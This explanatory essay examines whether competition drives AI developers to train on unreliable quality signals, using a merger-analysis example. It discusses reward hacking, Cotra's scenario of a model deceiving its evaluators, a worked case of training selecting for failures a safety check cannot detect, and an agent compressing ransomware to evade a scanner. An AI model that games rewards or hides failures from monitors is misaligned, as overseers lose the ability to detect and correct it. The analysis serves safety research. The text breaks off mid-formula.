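# Competitive pressure to train AI models on any available measure of quality

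## Training signals, oversight and the plan to catch only the worst failures

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, compete on the quality of their models' outputs. To improve the outputs, a company needs a way to tell better ones from worse ones, and it trains the model on those judgments. This gets harder as models take on work that their makers cannot easily judge. Given this difficulty, one modest plan for keeping AI safe is for people to stop grading fine differences in quality and only catch outrageous failures. Critics of the plan argue that competition will push developers to train on every measure of quality they can find, reliable or not.

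Suppose a company is thinking of buying a rival and has an AI model analyze the merger. The model reads both firms' accounts, forecasts their combined earnings, estimates the savings from combining them and recommends a price. The analysis is a hundred pages long, and nobody will know for years whether the advice was sound.

### How a score changes a model

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent but not yet very useful. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive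 order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been post-trained, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

A training signal is any score, label or comparison that changes a model's behavior during training. In one part of post-training, the model learns to imitate example answers. In another, which is the focus here, the developer has the model write many outputs, scores each one, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents this second part as ordinary text-prediction training, except that each response counts in proportion to its reward, so higher-reward responses get stronger reinforcement.

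The usual recipe also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and the two together have an exact solution, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, take as their starting point. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model produces output y, r(y) for the score of that output, and β for the strength of the penalty. The ideal trained model then produces y with probability proportional to

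π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

If the starting model is equally likely to write either of two merger analyses and one scores one point higher, the trained model writes the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1. When β is 0.2, it does so about 148 times as often. Small differences in score produce large differences in behavior, so it matters a great deal where the scores come from.

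### Four sources of signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT a success, relies on human comparisons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. People judge outputs, often by picking the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the original model to score well with the reward model. In the merger case, experienced bankers would pick the better analysis from each pair, and the reward model would then score thousands of analyses that no banker has read. Developers ask people to compare answers because, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

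A reward model turns those choices into a single number per output. In the most common design, which Lambert derives step by step, the predicted probability that a judge prefers analysis A to analysis B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. During training, the developer gives the model pairs with known choices and penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave 73% to the analysis the banker picked, and 1.31 if it gave 27%, which leads to a larger correction.

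Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale has no natural zero, so a reward model of this kind can rank two merger analyses correctly without giving any information about whether either is fit to use.

Early work with models the size of GPT-3 needed relatively few human comparisons. The blog post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* puts the number at about 50,000, along with 300,000 training episodes, few enough for people to have labeled every episode by hand. Agents now do much longer tasks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton on work at Google DeepMind, notes that a single attempt can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too long for people to judge quickly.

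In AI feedback, an AI model produces the labels, scores or comparisons in place of a person, often using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share that the output meets. A rubric for the merger analysis might give five points for reconciling the target's debts with its latest accounts, three for testing the price against a fall in revenue and two for explaining the regulatory risk. An analysis that does only the first two scores 0.8. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses this method at scale. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using a rubric-guided AI judge instead of the extensive human annotation that RLHF would need.

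For easier tasks, DeepSeek relies on simple rules and test cases. These produce outcome rewards, which depend on the result of a task and not on the method the model used. They suit mathematics and programming, where, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a program can compare an answer with a known solution. *RLBFF* (2025) notes that such automatic checks are precise but cover only correctness, while human feedback can cover any aspect of quality but usually lacks explicit criteria. A program can confirm that the merger spreadsheet balances, but it cannot score the recommended price, and whether the merger paid off becomes known too late to use in training.

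Deployment metrics are a company's measurements of a product in use, such as thumbs-up ratings, retention or sales. The seller of the merger model could count how often bankers approve a draft or how many clients renew. Casper and colleagues expected cost to push companies toward free data from product users, and warned that such data can be biased or deliberately corrupted. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes and disputes a proposal that goes further, using people's reported satisfaction to tune the reward function itself. Companies may also train on text from users, which differs from these metrics because it carries no score. DeepSeek (2026) discloses that a small portion of the question-and-answer pairs in its later training may draw on user input.

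Each of these signals is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Training a model hard enough on a proxy can raise its score while its work gets worse.

### Rejecting the worst and ranking the best

Two people might now review the merger model's work. One, a coarse overseer, checks only for egregious failures, which are outputs so harmful or deceptive that a competent reviewer who saw them clearly would reject them outright. Examples include fabricated figures and hidden sabotage, such as a formula that drops the target's pension debts so that the buyer overpays.

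A fine-grained grader has a different job, which is to rank acceptable outputs by how good they are. It might have to decide which of two honest, competent analyses is better when one takes a more cautious view of the savings and the other is more thorough about how long regulators will take. That judgment is a fine-grained quality signal. A comment under *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* describes a case where both jobs arise. The reviewer of an AI's code change has to rate how good it is and also determine whether it is actively harmful, for instance because it adds a security hole.

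People could plausibly still catch the worst failures after they have lost the ability to rank sound analyses. If a model fabricates a revenue figure, a reviewer can find the error by comparing the figure with the relevant page of the accounts, without being a better banker than the model. To judge which of two sound analyses is better, the reviewer has no such reference and must weigh forecasts, risks and omissions against each other, a skill in which the model may have overtaken them.

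AI can also help people find flaws in AI output. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers an AI that writes long and complex legal contracts. Two copies of an AI compete to point out flaws in each other's output, and a person has the easier job of deciding whether the flaws are real. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives early evidence that such help is useful. People found 50% more flaws with AI critiques than without them, though the task was not hard for humans. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) argues that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate models' output without help, and describes training AI critics that caught bugs in real-world data.

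The coarse check also takes less time. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could understand almost any single action if they spent long enough on it, but they have too many actions to oversee to do that for each one. At an hour per merger analysis, grading 300,000 training episodes would take 300,000 hours. An auditor who read one in a thousand would need 300 hours. A habit of fabrication that appeared in one analysis in a hundred would turn up about three times in that sample. Sabotage in one analysis in ten thousand would most likely not turn up at all, so sampling suits common failures much better than rare ones. The post also mentions that if larger models learn more from each label, developers may do best with far fewer labels and spend much more on each, which would favor fine-grained grading.

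It is uncertain how well people would catch even egregious failures. The definition of such a failure refers to a reviewer who sees it clearly, and getting a clear view can take most of the reviewer's effort. An article in ACM Queue points out that anyone can spot a gibberish book summary, but checking a coherent one may require reading the book. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, and another in which people overlooked security holes that AI assistants had put into code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that reviewing only the outputs of AI agents does not reliably catch errors, and recommends that people supervise the work while it is under way.

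Better models may make oversight harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying very accurate output can take more effort, because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Some of the encouraging experiments may also overstate how well human reviewers do. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalyzed earlier work and found that the human evaluators probably owed part of their success to knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI outputs as getting better at seeming good faster than at being good, especially where checking is hard. For example, a hurried overseer could easily miss an error buried in a polished merger analysis.

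None of this is a reason to prefer fine-grained grading, since a fine-grained grader has to do everything a coarse overseer does and more. Coarse oversight is still less demanding, which makes it attractive as models become more capable than their judges.

### What the coarse check leaves out

Training on the coarse check alone would make egregious failures rarer, but among the merger analyses that pass, the better ones would become no more common relative to the rest. Suppose every acceptable analysis scores 1 and every egregious failure scores 0. The exponential term in the formula for the trained model is then the same for any two acceptable analyses, so the trained model writes them in the same proportion as the starting model did.

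Developers want better responses, and Zhang and colleagues give a reason to think that ranking the best responses correctly matters most. In their theoretical model, a reward that correctly ranked only the best 10% of responses and misgraded all the others still came close to the best achievable result at moderate amounts of training. Mistakes among the best responses made performance collapse. They then used AI-written rubrics to train a small model on finance questions, among other subjects. With the initial rubrics, it won 37.2% of comparisons against a stronger version of the same model. After the researchers refined the rubrics to distinguish between several very good and varied answers, it won 49.6%. The researchers deliberately used the same AI model to write the rubrics and judge the comparisons, to isolate the effect of refinement, but scores on a separate benchmark of professional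 finance questions also rose, from 0.269 to 0.302.

A developer who trained only on the coarse check would forgo these gains. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, an online post, recommends accepting a similar limit by building AI for simpler behaviors that people can competently judge without AI help. It also suggests deploying a system only when unaided and AI-assisted reviewers both find it safe. One commenter doubts that companies would hold back, predicting that for-profit firms will make superhuman training techniques a top priority once they are feasible.

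A less strict arrangement is separation, in which the developer trains on the finer signals but keeps the safety check apart from them. It is unclear whether competing developers will leave the finer signals unused or, if they use them, keep them away from the check.

According to the pressure argument, the plan to catch only the worst failures will fail because a developer who leaves out a useful signal loses ground to one who trains on it, so even unreliable signals end up in training. Defenders of keeping oversight separate from training reply that a coarse check can still catch the worst failures, whatever signals the developer uses to make the model more capable. A third view is that commercial pressure corrects bad signals, because customers want work that is actually good and a developer who trains on a misleading signal will lose them.

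## Why competition may force developers to use every signal

Written out in full, the pressure argument has five premises:

1. Customers notice fine differences in the quality of AI output and choose products accordingly.
2. Training on a signal that correlates with quality improves the product, even when the signal is unreliable.
3. A developer who trains only on a coarse check forgoes that improvement.
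4. Some rival will take the improvement, and developers who refuse it will lose customers.
5. One network carries the effects of all its training signals, so the safety check has to work on a model that the flawed signal has helped to shape.

If all five are true, developers will train on fine-grained quality signals whether or not those signals are reliable. The people looking for egregious failures will then be examining a model that has learned to score well on those signals. This can happen even if no developer is reckless. Every company selling merger analyses might prefer that nobody train on client ratings, but each would still do it if it expected the others to.

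### What would refute the premises

The premise about customers would be false if buyers stopped caring about quality beyond a certain level and chose on price, speed or compatibility with their other software. A blind trial could test the premise by showing clients pairs of analyses that experts have ranked and checking whether the clients prefer the same ones. For merger advice they might not, because the results take a long time to arrive. That delay makes the training signal unreliable and also keeps clients from judging the product. The premise is therefore strongest as a claim about apparent quality, since clients can tell at once which analysis has more detail, reads better and answers their follow-up questions, and they can pay for that.

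An unreliable signal can be worth training on if its errors are random. Suppose a judge picks the better of two analyses only 60% of the time. If 101 such judges make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Training on many comparisons averages out random mistakes in much the same way, but not mistakes that most judges share. If bankers tend to overrate long analyses, extra comparisons only teach the model more precisely how much they like length. To refute the premise for a given signal, someone would have to train on it and find that scores rose while the work got no better.

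If coarse oversight supplies the only score, a developer loses the gain from finer signals, because coarse oversight cannot rank acceptable analyses. The developer might still get the same improvement from a larger pretrained model or better example answers to imitate, in which case refusing the finer signals would not put it at a disadvantage. A developer who trains on the finer signals and runs the coarse check alongside them also avoids the loss. The argument against that arrangement depends entirely on how the shared network affects the check.

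The premise about rivals requires only one company willing to use the signal, but that company must also win enough business to force the others to follow. Laws, liability for bad advice or an agreement between developers could prevent this. The signal could also be too expensive. If expert rankings of merger analyses cost more than clients will pay for the improvement, no rival has a reason to buy them.

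The remaining issue is the shared network. A neural network has one set of weights, which successive training signals adjust. The claim that this makes egregious failures more common or harder to spot is an inference. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model, one with the finer signal and one without, and counting how many egregious failures each copy produces and how many of them reviewers catch. If the results were the same for both copies, the flawed signal would not have harmed oversight.

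### The pull of end-to-end training

Much of the reasoning about training gains and rivals appeared in a 2022 discussion of what people should supervise when they train AI. Ought, the organization behind the AI research assistant Elicit, started the discussion that April with a post contrasting two kinds of system. In a process-based system, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each one. In an outcome-based system, the developer trains the whole system on its final results.

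One of the post's examples is an adviser for business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns, so training favors decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor with AI tools. As a middle option, a developer could use predicted long-term metrics only to choose among actions that already look about equally good. This closely resembles the approach to merger analyses expected under competitive pressure, in which people decide which analyses are acceptable and an uncertain metric ranks them.

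Ought called outcome-based optimization an "attractor", a state that developers drift into and find hard to leave. For example, a system that advises on mergers might have one component that extracts debts from the accounts, one that forecasts the savings and one that writes the recommendation. A person can check each component's work. If the developer then adjusts all three together to raise client ratings, the ratings could improve, but the first component may no longer report the debts accurately, because training now favors whatever numbers lead to well-rated reports. Ought thought that end-to-end training of this kind could almost always do better, "at least according to any one metric", but higher client ratings may not mean better merger advice.

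The history of machine learning gave the claim some support. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones and did much better on standard benchmarks. Ought also noted that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcome metrics than for collecting feedback on process. But it thought either approach could still prevail. Most software at the time either used no machine learning or used it only for small steps that people could interpret, and Ought expected the pressure toward end-to-end training to ease as process-based systems improved.

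*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* suggested that process-based systems could also be an attractor, though a weaker one than outcome-based systems. One part of such a system would propose changes, and another would reject any change that raised a metric but left a component without a clear role. A commenter on the post asked why the people maintaining a system would add this rule when they would "face strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric". The same commenter also gave two practical reasons for restraint. Modular systems can be cheaper, because companies can reuse one general vision network in many different robots. And a system trained only on an outcome may misbehave in conditions its training did not cover, which its maintainers would want to avoid for their own sake. Another commenter questioned whether complicated processes are easier to make safe, and thought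 people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that, on a set of mathematics problems, feedback on each step of a solution led to significantly better performance than feedback on the final result, even when the researchers judged performance by final results. This counts against the claim that outcome training almost always does better. However, it gives little support to coarse oversight, because grading every step is a finer signal than grading the answer, and the model improved when the developer added these judgments. The result also did not settle industry practice, and DeepSeek was still using outcome rewards for easily checked tasks in 2026.

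### Safety schemes that have to stay competitive

*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (Kokotajlo, 2019) conjectures that the strongest AI will come from the best algorithms, trained toward the best objectives on the best data, and that a system missing any of these will be much less competitive. ("Prosaic" alignment means making AI safe with the kinds of methods already in use.) If so, a safety-minded developer could train a system from scratch inside a safety scheme, for example by teaching it only to win debates before human judges, and accept a weaker product. Alternatively, the developer could train the strongest system available and then retrain it for safety, but the first stage might produce a model with its own goals that merely behaves well during the second.

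In the merger advice example, the developer can train on the coarse check alone and sell duller analyses, or train on everything and then try to remove the fabrication and sabotage. Kokotajlo also distinguished two ways of falling behind, both forms of what researchers call an alignment tax. A safe system might be ready at the same time as an unsafe one but cost much more, or it might cost the same but arrive later. Kokotajlo was more worried about the delay.

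A commenter on the post proposed a third option, training for both purposes at once. An AI that acts and an AI that answers questions about what the first one knows would share a network, so each adjustment would affect both and they would improve together. The commenter argued that if the developer adds question-answering later, its answers will be less well informed than the agent's decisions, and so not good enough to specify catastrophically bad behavior. A check that draws on the model's own knowledge of the accounts might catch a missing pension debt that an outside check would overlook.

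The proposal depends on whether a network has to be more than slightly larger to do both jobs, and whether joint training takes much longer to find such a network. Researchers can measure both. A skeptic doubted that mixing tasks from an unrelated field into the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, would work. The reply was that even unrelated tasks would probably slow training by less than a factor of ten, and that answering questions about StarCraft would draw on much the same knowledge as playing it.

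Kokotajlo later conceded that the dilemma does not arise if the strongest AI turns out not to be an agent pursuing goals. A still later comment concluded that pretrained language models were probably not such agents and that the earlier doubt had been excessive. This is reassuring about the model developers start with, but the argument about competitive pressure concerns what they do to it in post-training.

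### A check that leaves the incentive in place

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) describes a scenario in which an imaginary company, Magma, trains a single model, Alex, for both quality and safety. Alex learns a wide range of tasks, with rewards from human judgments, automatic scores and the outputs of other models. When Alex gives business advice, its reward might combine how promising the advice sounds to evaluators with how well it works when people follow it, minus a penalty for illegal or immoral plans.

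Magma takes safety seriously in the ordinary sense. When its researchers find Alex being deceptive, they change the training data or the penalties until the behavior stops, and eventually Alex passes every test they can devise. Cotra argues that this would not make Alex honest. Because evaluators make systematic mistakes, some dishonest answers earn more reward than honest ones, and a model that understands its evaluators well enough can learn to recognize these cases. She calls this playing "the training game". Penalizing the lies that testers find changes which behavior is rewarded, but it leaves an incentive to deceive. Honesty could earn as much reward as the dishonest strategy only if training contained no case in which Alex could see that deception would earn more.

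In one of Cotra's examples, which could also arise in merger advice, Alex might improve a supply chain's day-to-day efficiency, which evaluators notice, at the expense of its resilience to rare but very costly shortages, which they are less likely to notice.

Cotra's scenario assumes that companies are "racing forward", meaning that they train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models become dangerous. She adopts this assumption to see what would follow, and says she is not asserting it. She does expect that someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to race ahead and that everyone else will feel at least some pressure to get there first, but she offers no market evidence for this. Alex is also far more capable than a merger model needs to be, since it can automate scientific research and understands its own training in detail. A developer could accept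 her whole account of Alex and still think a coarse check would work on less capable systems.

### A model of measured and unmeasured work

A flawed signal can also do damage without any deception, by drawing effort away from whatever it does not measure. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has raised a similar worry about whole societies pursuing easy-to-measure goals, but the basic theory is older and concerns human employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrated it with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test.

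In a small version of the model, an agent divides effort between two tasks. The employer can measure the first, t₁, but not the second, t₂. The agent chooses both to maximize

a·t₁ + b·t₂ − ½(t₁² + t₂²) − g·t₁·t₂.

Here a is the reward for each unit of measured work. The agent's own motivation to do the unmeasured work is b, since teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay. The squared terms make each further unit of effort more costly than the last. The number g describes how the tasks interact. When g is positive the tasks are substitutes, which means, in the definition given by *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), that effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. When g is negative they are complements, and effort on one makes the other easier. As long as the agent does some of each, the best choice is

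t₁ = (a − g·b) / (1 − g²) and t₂ = (b − g·a) / (1 − g²).

For a merger model, t₁ might be the detail and polish that client ratings measure, and t₂ the checking of debts and forecasts, which the ratings miss. Suppose b is 1, a unit of checking is worth three times as much as a unit of polish, and the developer raises the reward for polish from 1 to 1.8.

| Interaction between tasks | Reward a | Polish t₁ | Checking t₂ | Total value t₁ + 3t₂ |
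|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (g = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Substitutes (g = 0.5) | 1.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Complements (g = −0.5) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Complements (g = −0.5) | 1.8 | 3.07 | 2.53 | 10.67 |

When checking and polishing are substitutes, checking almost disappears, and the analysis loses a fifth of its value even though its polish more than doubles. Both increase when they are complements.

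Adding to a reward can raise total value even when the tasks are substitutes. If a unit of t₂ is worth v units of t₁, each unit added to the reward changes total value by (1 − v·g)/(1 − g²), which is negative only when v·g exceeds 1. If g is 0.5, the extra reward does harm only if checking is worth more than twice as much as polish. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general version of this condition and point out that, when it holds, an employer may do best not to reward a useful task, even one it can measure perfectly.

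The argument from competitive pressure is strongest when clients judge a product by the same visible features that the training signal measures. In the example, if clients can see only polish, a developer who raises the reward appears to have more than doubled the product's quality, and rivals have to respond. But the product's total value has fallen by a fifth, so the developer should lose clients who can see that value.

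The theory itself often recommends restraint in rewarding what is easy to measure. Consider a contractor who remodels homes. Punctuality is easy to measure, but courtesy and attention to detail are not. If a job that lacks both of those qualities is worthless, and the contractor will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, the best contract in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model pays a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw the same lesson for AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A developer might have to under-reward a self-driving car for speed so that weaker, less reliable rewards for cooperating with other drivers have their full effect. In some cases, the developer may be right to leave an easily measured result out of the reward altogether. A developer could do this for purely commercial reasons, to get a better car.

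Splitting the job is another remedy. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers may do best to give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The strong incentives then cannot draw anyone away from work that is hard to measure. Keeping a safety check separate from capability training resembles this arrangement. But some tasks cannot be separated. A worker paid per item, for example, may always be able to work faster by taking less care. Similarly, the polish and accuracy of a merger analysis cannot be assigned to different workers, because one network produces the whole analysis.

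### How far the comparison with training holds

Training does resemble employment in the main respect, which is that behavior shifts toward whatever earns a reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build an AI version of the multitask model on this similarity. Their agent spreads a fixed budget of effort over many aspects of quality, of which the evaluation covers only some. A number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, as opposed to the developer's real aims. If the developer values an aspect at w and the evaluation rewards it at r, the agent's weight on that aspect, relative to the developer's, is

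λ·(r/w) + (1 − λ).

For an aspect that the evaluation misses, the first term is zero. If λ is 0.6 and the evaluation rewards polish at twice its true worth, polish gets a relative weight of 1.6 and unmeasured checking gets 0.4. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into the unmeasured aspects than it would under the developer's own weights, and normally puts in less.

The problem will probably grow as agents gain tools, because tools can also go wrong in combination. If a fifth of all pairs of tools interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 19 aspects of quality to evaluate, and an agent with 40 tools has at least 196. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of quality it covers falls toward zero.

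The proof compares the agent with an ideal one that has the same budget. A developer deciding whether to use a signal instead compares the model trained with it to the model trained without it. Training can make a model more capable overall, which a fixed budget does not allow for. Wang and Huang accept that unmeasured aspects can benefit from work on related ones, as when better reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. This corresponds to a negative g in the two-task example. A merger model that learned to read accounts more closely might write analyses that were more accurate and that clients rated higher. Only experiments can show the sign of g for a particular signal, and the sign may change during training if the model improves first by learning more and later by pleasing its raters.

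Motivation also differs between employees and AI systems. Employees have their own interests, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that an AI's goal comes from its designer, so in principle the two share the same goal. In practice, their goals conflict because the reward the designer specifies differs from what the designer wants. The nearest equivalent of b in a language model is its behavior before this stage of training, along with the penalty for departing from it. A developer can strengthen both, which a school cannot easily do with a teacher's love of the subject.

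The two-task example also poorly describes the failures that coarse oversight is meant to catch. In the example, the agent can at worst neglect a task, with t₂ falling to zero, but it cannot actively fabricate a revenue figure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model does allow for agents who manipulate accounting figures. Wang and Huang go further and conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, but they analyze this only partially.

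The coarse check is also a measurement. If the developer trains on it, avoiding egregious failures becomes a measured task that the developer can reward as heavily as necessary. Under the multitask model, quality should then suffer mainly in work that neither signal measures, such as a revenue forecast that looks reasonable but that the AI never tested.

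## The view that coarse oversight can stay separate from capability training

Defenders of separation argue that much of a model's capability comes from pretraining and from tasks with checkable results, so developers need little fine-grained grading by people. They also argue that a check for egregious failures can have its own data, graders and authority. Some add that developers can choose to build systems for simpler, checkable jobs instead of an "AI chief executive". Different people make these arguments, and some who make one reject another.

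### Capability without fine-grained grading

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, supports the argument about checkable tasks. It mostly addresses outputs that people find hard to judge, but it also describes cases where they need no help judging, because good examples are easy to obtain or a program can verify the behavior. A merger model could learn this way to reconcile debts with the accounts and build spreadsheets that balance, without a banker ranking its work. If most useful capability came from such sources, developers would have little reason to pay experts for fine judgments, so how much they spend on expert graders tests the claim.

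Those who emphasize competitive pressure reply that open-ended work has no checkable result. A merger client, for example, is paying for a recommended price, so a developer who trains only on the checkable parts of the work could fall behind a rival who also trains on bankers' rankings.

One answer is that skills carry over. A model that has learned to trace figures through a set of accounts should recommend better-founded prices, even if nobody has scored its prices. How far skills carry over is an empirical question, but DeepMind's plan does not depend on it. The plan is to use AI critiques and debates to judge difficult outputs better, and then to train on those judgments. This means training on fine-grained quality signals for open-ended work, so the case for separation has to rest on keeping the safety check apart from those signals.

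### Separate data

A safety check can be kept separate from capability training by giving it its own data, giving it its own term in the reward, or leaving it out of training altogether. These protect against different things, and a developer who separates only the data may still train the model to get past the check.

The underlying idea is to measure safety and quality separately. The post *learning with catastrophes* describes an algorithm by two numbers, its probability of catastrophic failure and the reward it earns when no catastrophe occurs. The goal is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. This definition does not limit how fine-grained the reward can be.

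*Safe RLHF* (2023) puts the idea into practice with separate data. The researchers train a reward model on human comparisons of how helpful responses are, and a "cost model" on separate comparisons of how harmless they are. The cost model also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, which gives it a threshold between the two that an ordinary reward model lacks.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the cost model still learns from comparisons, so when given two harmless responses, it has to assign a higher cost to the one that seems slightly less safe. In two examples that people had labeled safe, the older cost model gave scores of 0.80 and 0.70, both on the unsafe side of the threshold, while a classifier gave 0.05 and 0.35. If this criticism is right, a check that learns from rankings drifts toward fine-grained grading of safety, and coarse oversight would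 work better with pass-or-fail labels.

Separating the graders is a matter of how a developer organizes its teams. For tests of safeguards against deliberate misuse, DeepMind's plan recommends that the people trying to break the safeguards work apart from those who build them, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. The testers could be an internal team or outside partners. But separate graders can only advise unless a rule gives them authority, such as the rule in *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* that a developer should not deploy a system unless the reviewers find it safe.

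### A penalty for detected failures

A developer with a separate check may be tempted to put its verdict into the reward. The simplest version is

reward = q − K·d,

where q is the quality score, K is a large penalty, and d is 1 if the check detects an egregious failure and 0 if it does not. If the check catches a particular kind of failure with probability p, that failure earns q − K·p on average.

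Suppose an honest merger analysis gets a quality score of 6, and a dishonest one gets 7 because its false picture of the target company makes the advice look stronger.

| Analysis | Quality q | Chance of detection p | Average reward, K = 100 | Average reward, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Invented revenue figure | 7 | 50% | −43 | −493 |
| Slightly altered forecasts | 7 | 0.5% | 6.5 | 2 |
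| Omission the check cannot detect | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The penalty works well against invented revenue figures. Altered forecasts still raise the expected reward when K is 100, because dishonesty does so whenever p is smaller than the gain in quality score divided by K, which is 1% here. Raising K to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 0.1%, and altered forecasts then reduce the expected reward. But no value of K affects the omission, because an undetected failure keeps its full quality score.

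Training can then make the hidden failures much more common. Suppose the starting model produces each kind of dishonest analysis once in 10,000 attempts, and the penalty for drifting from that model has strength β = 0.2. If K is 100, the ideal trained model almost never invents revenue figures. It alters forecasts in about 0.12% of analyses and makes the undetectable omission in about 1.5%, nearly 150 times the starting rate. The check flags only about six analyses in a million, so the developer sees an almost perfect record.

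This result holds only if the quality score favors the dishonest analysis. Otherwise, training would not make the omission more common. A larger penalty also causes problems when the check makes mistakes. If the check wrongly flags one honest analysis in 1,000, a penalty of 1,000 lowers the average reward for honesty by one point, and the model learns to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms, such as frank discussion of pension debts.

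*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a hypothetical agent that earns money by using a computer. The agent discovers ransomware, and a scanner detects the malicious code it sends. If the developer trains against the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code to avoid detection. The paper compares this to antibiotic resistance, because training against a weak monitor selects for the failures that the monitor does not detect.

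Even a good detector leaves some risk if the developer uses it only during training. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe but costs too much to run on every output after training. The developer would still have to estimate how often the finished model fails on the inputs it later receives.

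### A check that never enters training

The alternative is to leave the check out of the reward and use it only to block outputs. *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022) is an interview with a researcher who helped build such a system. A classifier, a model that sorts outputs into categories, screened the text from a generator. The researchers did not fine-tune the generator, and users could keep drawing samples until one passed. If a model fabricates figures in 1% of its merger analyses and a classifier catches 90% of those, about 0.1% of the released analyses contain fabrications. Because the check is not part of the reward, training does not push the model toward the kinds of fabrication that the classifier misses.

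*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* applies this idea to monitoring. It proposes that developers first try to train an aligned model and then, in case that failed, treat the model like an untrusted insider by limiting its access and logging and monitoring its actions. The paper also recommends monitoring the model during training, but warns that using the monitor as a training signal could lead the model to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it.

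Leaving out the penalty makes dishonest analyses more common. In the merger example, training on the quality score alone makes each of the three dishonest kinds appear in about 1.4% of analyses, for a total of 4.3%, compared with 1.6% under the penalty. However, the check now flags about seven analyses in a thousand, so the developer can see that the quality score is rewarding fabrication and can fix the score. Under the two-term reward, the developer loses that warning because training removes the failures that would have triggered it.

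Undetectable omissions are about as common whether or not the check is used in training. Keeping a check out of training preserves its ability to detect the kinds of failure it could already detect, but doesn't help it detect others. Part of the argument about competitive pressure therefore still holds, because training on a flawed quality signal can still produce failures that no reviewer recognizes.

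A developer can also bring the check back into training unintentionally. Cotra's hypothetical company retrains its model until the tests stop finding deception, so the tests help select the final model. Choosing among a few candidate models applies much less pressure than scoring millions of outputs, but it is the same kind of pressure. The design of the check also cannot guarantee that companies would choose to keep a useful signal out of training.

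### Approval without results

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a change to capability training itself. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), targets reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an early action sets up a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits each action with

its own reward + the expected sum of all later rewards.

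Suppose the merger model first writes a working summary of the accounts and then recommends a price. It may learn to slant the summary, because slanted summaries lead to recommendations that clients rate highly. MONA removes the later rewards, and each action earns only

rᴵ + rᴬ,

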